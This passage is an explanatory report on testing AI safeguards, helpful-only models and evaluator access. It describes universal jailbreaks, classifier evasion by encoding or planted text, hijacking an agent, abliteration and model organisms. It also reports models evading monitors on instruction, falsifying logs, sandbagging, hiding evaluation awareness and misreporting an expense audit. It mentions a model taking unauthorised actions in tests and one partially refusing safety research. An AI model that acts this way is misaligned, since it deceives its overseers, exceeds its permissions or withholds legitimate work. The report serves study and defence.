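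These percentages do not carry over to commercial products. The researchers chose a weakly aligned model because they could not study joint failures if the layers rarely failed. Their best classifier let through 19% of attacks when they switched to another kind, so even a single layer's score holds only for the attacks used to measure it.

### What government testers found in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described tests of their safeguards by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

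According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and helpful-only model variants "with certain guardrails removed". The testers could also read the safety monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it assesses an exchange. Unlike a blocked answer, this can show why an attack failed. OpenAI switched off account bans and certain mitigations so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately.

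UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a subject instead of just one. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Some weaknesses in the product's configuration let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. The testers found these by testing the product end to end, and tests of single layers could easily have missed them.

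OpenAI reports that by the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Universal attacks on it required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags while the testers were developing them, so monitoring would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. If bans had been enforced on the testers, they might never have completed those attacks.

Anthropic offered a similar range of access. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks, and models ranging "from completely unprotected versions to models with full safeguards". Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defences. They also saw the classifiers' scores in real time, so they could tell whether a change had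 brought an attack closer to working.

The government testers found that attackers could disguise, encode or break up harmful material so that the classifiers missed it, and could mislead the classifiers with planted text. Anthropic patched the planted-text weakness and improved its detection of disguised material. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, and the company restructured its safeguard architecture instead of blocking only that attack.

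Anthropic also says that helpful-only variants allowed more precise scoring of harmful outputs. A jailbreak may get an answer out of a model but make the answer worse, so testers need something to compare it with. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale on which 0 means no help and 1 means as much help as the model would give before any safeguards. Scoring on this scale requires a model without safeguards, even when the test itself is run with every safeguard on.

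CAISI, by contrast, red-teamed the released version of ChatGPT Agent, though early access had helped its team understand the design. OpenAI does not mention disabling any safeguards for this work. CAISI found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Skilled testers can therefore find serious problems in a released product, but the other protections made these flaws easy to dismiss.

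Nearly all the public detail about these tests comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but refers readers to the companies for the findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. The companies' claim that deeper access helped is plausible, since they list specific repairs, but nobody has published how many of the weaknesses the testers would have found with ordinary access.

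### Results from 2026

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.5 show why separate results for each safeguard are useful. Experts who kept trying got past the model's refusals, but the classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the final launch version blocked them. A single pass mark for the whole product would have hidden that the refusals had failed and that the product depended on the classifier.

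The cybersecurity safeguards did worse. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check the final set because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. A second attempt by UK AISI, which had just broken the safeguards, would have provided stronger evidence. This suggests that testers should have access for long enough to check the fixes.

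A layer can also get weaker while the product as a whole improves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks and respects security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But its chain of thought is a less reliable guide for monitors, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes succeeded. A model that behaves well in ordinary use gives a monitor few chances to miss bad behaviour, so OpenAI had to induce that behaviour to test the monitor.

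NIST (2026) states that developers "frequently" give CAISI, a US government tester, models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations in total, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST says developers provide these models so that CAISI can evaluate capabilities and risks relevant to national security, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations also tested the safeguards themselves.

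### Classifiers that record but do not block

A milder option than switching a classifier off is to run it in record-only mode, where it logs what it would have blocked. The tester can then send the same requests to the ordinary model and to a helpful-only version with a recording classifier, and count how many would get past the refusals, the classifier, or both. These counts replace the figures assumed in the invented example.

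Clymer and colleagues also propose switching off account bans during the main test. If a developer keeps banning its testers, they spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results become more erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent evading safeguards. The size of the penalty depends on how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which a separate team works out. The final result is an estimate of how much time an attacker would need to get a given number of harmful requests answered.

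OpenAI has used a similar mode to study how models behave. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, with security infrastructure as bait, and kept the safeguards in "observation-only mode". Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. Active safeguards might have stopped these attempts early and made it harder to see what Sol would do.

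Some monitoring in ordinary products also works this way. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, uses real-time classifiers to block answers and more powerful offline classifiers to identify jailbreak attempts.

Record-only mode is enough when a classifier or a ban is the only obstacle to the test, and it lets the developer keep monitoring the tester. But the model's refusals have no such mode, so testing how well an output classifier catches harmful answers still requires a helpful-only version of the model.

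Logs of long conversations also have to be interpreted carefully. A real block might end the session at the second step, while in record-only mode the tester can continue to the tenth. Counting all the later answers as successes would exaggerate the danger, but ignoring them would assume that a blocked attacker never starts again. Attackers also learn from being blocked, so testers in record-only mode need to see the classifier's decisions to adapt as an attacker would.

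### Should testers have more access than attackers?

One objection is that testers should face only what real attackers face. Real attackers may be unable to develop an attack that a tester found with bans disabled and the monitor's reasoning visible, in which case publishing it as a weakness of the product would be misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have the resources and conditions it gave UK AISI, and that some of the failures would be much harder to find without them.

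Deciding whether today's product is safe to sell requires tests under an attacker's conditions. The research organisation FAR.AI runs such tests and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

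However, that figure does not show how much easier misuse would become if one layer failed. Without its refusals, Fable 5 might be almost as hard to misuse as before, or it might be easy. The developer needs to know this before a jailbreak circulates, because it may then have only hours to decide whether to leave the product running. In the invented table, a developer whose classifier lets through 1% might reasonably keep its service open while it repairs the refusals, but one whose classifier lets through 50% probably should not.

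Extra access also makes up for some of the attackers' advantages. A small team tests a model for weeks, but a very large number of people may attack it after release, for as long as it is on sale. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to have at least the resources of the attackers they represent, who in their example are novices with less than $30,000. A tester who can see classifier scores may find in a day what many attackers would eventually find by trial and error.

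Not every tester needs every safeguard removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside assessors public or production-ready models by default, and helpful-only models or non-public information when an evaluation needs them. The default is enough for a team estimating how hard a product is to attack, but measuring what an output classifier catches after the refusals fail requires a helpful-only model.

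## What do alignment and interpretability researchers learn from unmitigated models?

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the intermediate values it computes. Both work with models that lack refusal training and with models deliberately made worse. But much of their work concerns propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when left to choose, and results from a version without safeguards can be badly misleading about that.

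### Which version to test

Refusals hide what a model can do, so a capability test should use a version that does not refuse. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, and safety training helps shape those tendencies, so removing it changes what the test measures.

OpenAI figures from March 2026 indicate how large the change can be. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released o3 model with a late snapshot from its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model is pushed strongly towards a goal and must record values that break a limit. The researchers check whether it falsifies the log. The early version misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and the released model in 0.7%. In another test, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will have an unwelcome result,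 such as the loss of some of its abilities. The rate of misaligned actions in this test rose from 1.7% before safety training to 10.8% in the released model.

A tester with only the early version would have overestimated log falsification more than a hundredfold and underestimated misbehaviour on the quiz by a factor of six, so no single correction could fix both errors.

Removing refusals from a finished model also has mixed effects. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) compares open-weight models with "abliterated" copies, in which the internal direction that produces refusals has been erased. When they came across wrongdoing, the ordinary Gemma-12B reported it to outsiders 43.4% of the time and the abliterated copy 6.9%. In Mistral-24B the rate fell by 99%. Data theft and tampering also fell in these two models, by 46% and 22%, but misaligned behaviour rose by 40% in Llama-8B and by 22% in Qwen-Coder.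 A researcher who studied whistleblowing only in a copy without refusals might wrongly conclude that it is rare in the original model.

Classifiers complicate the choice further, because they can make the product behave differently from the model. When Anthropic ran its usual behavioural audit on Claude Opus 5 with the classifiers on, several scores got worse because the classifiers pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which is less well aligned. Anthropic still considers the whole system safer, since the older model can do less harm. A researcher studying Opus 5 itself needs the classifiers off and the refusal training kept, as UK AISI had when it tested whether the model would sabotage safety research. Opus 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, and those refusals must have come from the model because no classifiers were running.

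Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, involves both capability and propensity. Anthropic looked for it in 850 transcripts of dangerous capability tests. Of these, 500 came from a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from the final Opus 5 and 150 from a near-final version. A grader flagged eighteen as at all suspicious or strange, and Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. The biology scores came from the helpful-only version, so its transcripts were the right ones for deciding whether to trust those scores. They are much weaker evidence about whether the released model would sandbag, especially given what happened to o3.

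### What safety training changes inside a model

Researchers can see what safety training did to a model by running the same prompts through it before and after the training and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The earlier version has not been trained to refuse requests, so a ban on such versions would make this comparison impossible.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the activations of base and finished versions of three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It found that simply subtracting one set of activations from the other mixes the effects of alignment with the effects of formatting, because the finished model receives its prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that the base model never saw. This inflated the effective rank of the difference, which is roughly the number of independent directions in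 which the activations moved, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

Controlling for the template was not enough to recover the direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. For that, Nakamura used a difference-in-differences. If *a* is the activation of the aligned model and *b* that of the base model, the standard form of such a contrast is

[*a*(harmful) − *a*(harmless)] − [*b*(harmful) − *b*(harmless)].

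Comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts cancels out anything that shifts both equally. With those shared shifts removed, the match with the known refusal direction rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A claim that safety training reorganises a model broadly could therefore partly reflect the effects of chat formatting.

The natural comparison for a frontier model is often the developer's helpful-only version, but the two differ in more than safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. It filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data, then trained the model to answer every query. The resulting model recommended suicide to users unprompted, a fault nobody had noticed. The researchers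 think the helpful-only training probably caused this. Anyone comparing the two versions might credit safety training with removing a tendency that the helpful-only training had introduced.

The opposite error is possible when a developer starts from a safety-trained model and trains it further to be helpful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of the gains from safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness alone. But *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes safety-trained models that reasoned more about how they were being rewarded after further capabilities training, though it does not examine this in depth. Some tendencies evidently survive later training better than others, so a developer that gives others access to a helpful-only model should explain how the model was trained.

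Despite these flaws, having both versions lets researchers test whether safety training protects a model against later damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They trained ordinary and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice or insecure code, then asked them 44 unrelated questions. One model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training gave no real protection.

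With reinforcement learning on o3-mini, however, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it copies someone else's. They could not have found this difference without a helpful-only version.

### Models with known faults

Nobody knows every fault in a real model, so an auditor who finds three faults cannot say how many she missed. Researchers therefore plant faults in a model, which they call a model organism, and check whether auditors who have not been told what the faults are can find them.

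For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess to it.

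Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet to play an assistant with the chosen fault, and collected 3,000 conversations that displayed each behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. The audited models started from a standard chat model, so the helpful-only model generated data but was not itself studied. An exemption limited to *testing* unmitigated models might not cover this use.

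An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the target continue many pieces of raw text without the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which was trained on documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which was trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. An auditing method tested on only one kind of model organism may therefore be much less reliable than it looks.

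Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% of its score for how natural its written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, much of the loss disappeared.

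The repair affected what interpretability tools could find. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most at exposing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a general knowledge test. A damaged model organism can therefore make a useful tool look ineffective. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a tool can also look more useful than it is, because narrow training may leave traces that are easier to read than those of a fault that arose naturally.

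Wang, Bau and Wallace propose a simple way to limit the damage. If *W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the weights after planting the fault, they use a mixture,

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁,

with *q* between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the fault, so the researcher looks for a value that preserves enough of both.

### Harmful examples for detectors

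Researchers need examples of bad behaviour to build a detector for it, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used their misaligned versions of GPT-4o as a source. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, to compare activations before and after the harmful training. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and artificially raised each one to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten of these features had the strongest effect.

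The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In this study, it separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Visible misbehaviour appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

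The unmitigated models in this study were the deliberately misaligned ones. The researchers say that GPT-4o itself, not its helpful-only version, wrote the bad advice. A helpful-only model becomes necessary when an ordinary model refuses to produce the examples, which is much more likely with weapons than with car maintenance. The researchers also acknowledge that the detector's task was easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could readily provoke it.

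A helpful-only model can also audit other models. Anthropic used a helpful-only Opus 4.8 as one of the investigators in its behavioural audit of Opus 5. The investigators play the user in about 3,200 sessions per target model, using scenarios from a mostly handwritten list of about 1,600, and can fake the results of the target's actions. This sometimes involves writing requests for help with fraud or weapons, which an ordinary model might decline to do.

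### Evaluation awareness

All of these tests are less informative if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass every behavioural evaluation and still be dangerous.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators can no longer deal with models' awareness of being tested through prompts and answers alone. Apollo, which tests frontier models for deception, edited o3's chain of thought in a project with OpenAI to see whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

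Reading the chain of thought will not catch a model's awareness of being evaluated if the model never writes it down. Anthropic found written signs of this awareness in 0.8% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, but found signs in the activations in 6.5%. In its later work on Opus 5, the model was auditing expenses, and nobody had mentioned a grader. As the model decided to count one receipt twice, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions returned "the grader likely won't care". The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but it didn't do so in the final report.

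Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw chain of thought and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with reduced safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested by altering its activations (steering), Apollo wants evaluators to have an equivalent tool.

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for auditors to see documents, data and the developer's test results. This case for access would hold even if the model did not detect that it was being tested. Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), make the argument more practical by matching tests to the access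 they need. For instance, ordinary red-teaming needs only prompts and answers, while steering requires some access to internals.

There is good evidence that awareness of being tested distorts results for o3, but the evidence for other models is weaker. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, increased modestly. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, had two possible explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion of a test may be one of the ways it recognises malicious requests, even in real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness in writing much more than earlier models did, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

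More realistic tests are an alternative to white-box access, but they only partly solve the problem of models recognizing tests. When UK AISI used new methods to make scenarios more realistic, Opus 5 said it might be in a test in 9.8% of one set of runs and 2.8% of another. But when the institute directly asked it to tell real usage data from synthetic copies, it was right 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it could not be confident the model's good results would hold in deployment.

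*AuditBench* also raises doubts about how much white-box tools help in practice. The tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on the models trained more strongly not to confess. None of the three best tools used activations. However, the benchmark did not test whether awareness distorts an audit, which is Apollo's main concern. Apollo's case is therefore strongest for a claim such as "this model does not deceive", because a deceptive model would also behave well in a test. It is weaker for the general claim that looking inside a model finds more faults.

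### Internals and missing safeguards are separate permissions

Apollo asks for activations and reduced-safeguard models in the same list, but many studies need only one of them.

| Work | Safeguards that had to be missing | Access beyond prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reading of Opus 5's activations | None | Activations |
| Helpful-only Claude writing conversations for *AuditBench* | Refusal training | None |
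| UK AISI's sabotage tests of Opus 5 | Classifiers | Chain of thought |
| OpenAI's search for the toxic persona | Alignment, deliberately undone | Activations, and the ability to change them |

The best tools in *AuditBench* had the target model complete raw text, write the user's side of a conversation or continue an answer that the auditor had begun. None of these involves looking inside the model or removing its refusals, but Anthropic does not generally let outside users begin an answer for Opus 4.6 or later models.

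Reading a model's activations leaves its refusals in place, but a researcher who can freely change the activations could suppress the refusal direction, much as abliteration does, and one who can freely fine-tune the model could train the refusals away. A developer should therefore treat permission for unrestricted steering or fine-tuning as permission to use an unmitigated model. It could avoid granting such broad access by offering a control that suppresses only the model's awareness of tests.

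### Small and open-weight models as substitutes

Most of the research on activations and planted faults uses models that anyone can download. The worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss could not show the upper limit of what a stronger model can do, but a finding about how training works might still apply to that model.

Emergent misalignment is the best example of such a finding. Researchers first saw it in GPT-4o. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report that others then reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Some methods that worked on small models have also worked on large ones. Tlaie and Farrell note that researchers scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic has used steering on its frontier models.

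Explanations have been less reliable. OpenAI looked for something like the toxic persona in the chain of thought of a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training and found none, even in tests where the model misbehaved most of the time. Training a model on bad advice and training it intensively for capability seem to produce different kinds of misalignment, so a theory based on the first may explain little about the second. In *ToolAlignBench*, the effects of removing refusals did not carry over from one open-weight model family to another. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their training methods produce models about as hard to audit as future frontier models will be.

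Evaluation awareness is probably the hardest subject to study on a substitute model. In o3, explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, although that training included no alignment tests. A small model without comparable training may never develop the trait. Researchers need snapshots of the frontier model from before and after its safety training to find out where the trait comes from and whether safety training removes it or only teaches the model not to mention it. Outside researchers sometimes get some of this access. For its July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. But a pre-release checkpoint may already have had safety training, in which case it can't show what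 the model was like before that training.

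## Who can use unmitigated models today, and on what terms?

Each developer decides who may use its unmitigated models. Some of its own staff and a few outside evaluators under agreement with the company have access. Vetted customers may get a model with fewer classifiers. Most academics get neither kind of access, and the terms can change between releases.

### Inside the companies

Companies publish little about which employees may use a helpful-only model. Some of the most direct evidence comes from questionnaires sent to AI companies in July and November 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades them on safety. The institute asked which safeguards each company requires when a frontier model goes into broad internal use. One option was to give only temporary access to helpful-only models, and only to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. Another was to log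 all model inputs and outputs in internal use and keep the logs for at least 30 days.

In July, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, ticked both options and reported that it checks all internal use for abnormal activity. Elon Musk's xAI ticked only the logging option and said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. OpenAI referred the institute to its framework for severe risks, which requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. OpenAI said it had no such model at the time, so its answer didn't cover who could use a helpful-only version of the models it did have.

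OpenAI gave the same answer in November. Two other companies told the Future of Life Institute that they give staff access to helpful-only models only for a limited time and only if they have a research need. One also keeps 30-day logs. Another company wrote that its safeguards depend on the product, the classifier, the type of harm and the use.

These answers are weak evidence of how companies control access. The companies reported on themselves, and a ticked box doesn't show how many employees have access, who approves their applications or how long "time-bound" is. An unticked box is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that any employee can use a helpful-only model or that the company doesn't keep one.

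The institute also asked in November whether outside safety tests finish before a model goes into broad internal use. One company said they do, another said the tests come afterwards, and a third said only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and offensive cyber skills come first. Where the tests come afterwards, staff across a company may be using a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

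For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. Such access lets outside evaluators learn much more about internal use than they could from a questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

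### Three kinds of access for outsiders

A company and a tester can mean very different things by "access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it and how long she has. It then combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

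| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and answers before release, training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, control over sampling, token probabilities, the classifiers' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective, direct access to the classifiers |
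| Information | System prompt, topics in and left out of the training data, list of safeguards and how well filters perform | Detailed evaluation methods, tool configurations | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

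At AL1, the tester can only send prompts and read the replies, so she finds rare behaviour by luck. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing it. At AL2, she can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, and use them to calculate how likely that answer is. At AL3, she can also look for signs of hidden abilities in the model's activations, which helps if the model is deliberately underperforming.

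Charnock and colleagues classify both access to a helpful-only model and the option to disable classifiers as black-box access, the shallowest kind. The label fits the tester's tools, since she still only sends prompts and reads outputs, but it doesn't indicate which safeguards the model has. An evaluator with black-box access may be testing the finished product or a version that will answer any question about pathogens.

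Charnock and colleagues describe black-box access as keeping strong security guarantees. This is true for model weights and trade secrets, which are harder to extract through prompts alone, but not for misuse. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. A security team should therefore check which version of the model the tester will prompt before treating black-box access as low-risk.

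All three levels include some way to use an unmitigated model, and from AL2 upwards a tester could also remove the refusals herself by fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues argue that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI expects at least AL1, and they think frontier companies could already provide AL2. But their argument is largely about what companies should provide. They relied on public information and concede that their levels may not match the access evaluators actually get.

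Companies have given outsiders some of what AL1 includes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers helpful-only models for safeguard testing.

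Google DeepMind has been less specific. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, say the company has let UK AISI test its most capable models since November 2023 and will now share proprietary models, data and ideas with it for joint research. They do not mention versions without safeguards. Some of the planned research, such as a study of AI's effects on the labour market, would hardly need them, but it is unclear whether the institute gets them when it tests for dangerous capabilities.

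### How long testers get

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had a week. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given testers more than 20.

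In one to three weeks, evaluators can run the tests they already have and try basic jailbreaks. They usually can't design new tests, build software around the model to help it with long tasks, or repeat runs that failed. Comparing a helpful-only version with the finished model requires even more work, because testers have to run everything twice.

Longer testing requires more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the tested version is no longer a good guide to the released one. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, since a tester who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples. Extra documents are much less useful to a tester who has only a week and may not have time to read them.

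Investigators had the same problem after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

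### Trusted access for customers

Trusted-access programmes give some customers a frontier model with fewer safeguards because their ordinary work requires it. The company vets an organisation, then gives it a less restricted version of a product it also sells to the public. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1 and lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). OpenAI's Daybreak programme also offers approved users less restrictive cyber safeguards.

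Anthropic began this kind of release in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected technology companies and critical infrastructure operators use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Governments can also affect who gets access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to both. After the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved US organisations.

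Trusted access programmes are a poor substitute for research access, mainly because they relax the classifiers but leave the model's refusal training in place. A trusted customer who tried to measure what Mythos 5.1 can do in biology would face the same refusals that hampered Anthropic's own tests, and would have no helpful-only version to use instead.

A customer usually gets the model at launch, whereas a pre-release evaluator gets it early enough to report problems while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch. An evaluator may also receive checkpoints and internal test results, which a company that only wants to secure its own software does not need.

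The two kinds of access also carry different risks. An evaluator may use a model without refusals for a week in a sandbox. A trusted customer's model still refuses some requests, but many employees may use it for months, connected to real systems. A company could therefore reasonably approve an organisation for one kind of access and not the other. A research exemption would not cover most trusted access, since a bank that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own software is not studying the model.

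### Why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting UK AISI test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company declined to submit the model to the institute but gave access to similar US organisations. It was the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. According to the Financial Times, British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

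The Cabinet Office, a British government department, told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release only the week before. The department did not publicly criticise Anthropic. Anthropic had not answered ITPro's request for comment by publication, and its reasons remained unconfirmed.

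American restrictions on Mythos models may not explain the decision. Ticong points out that Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5, even though it had also limited that model to selected US organisations. Those tests may have been a factor. In July, with its cyber safeguards disabled, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's tests, and Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. That could explain a delay to new cyber tests, but not why Anthropic would withhold a model from the institute altogether while US organisations received it.

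UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. But Fable's classifiers block some of the requests that matter most for testing dangerous capabilities, and Ticong reports that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 after its launch. Later access would still help the institute find problems, but too late to affect the safeguards at launch. The episode suggests that a government institute cannot plan its work around access that a developer grants one release at a time.

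The two organisations have continued to work together on the older model. On 23 October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report on the July tests. Kumari describes the two publications as a joint review. Both concern Mythos 5, so they do not show whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

### Evaluators inside the companies

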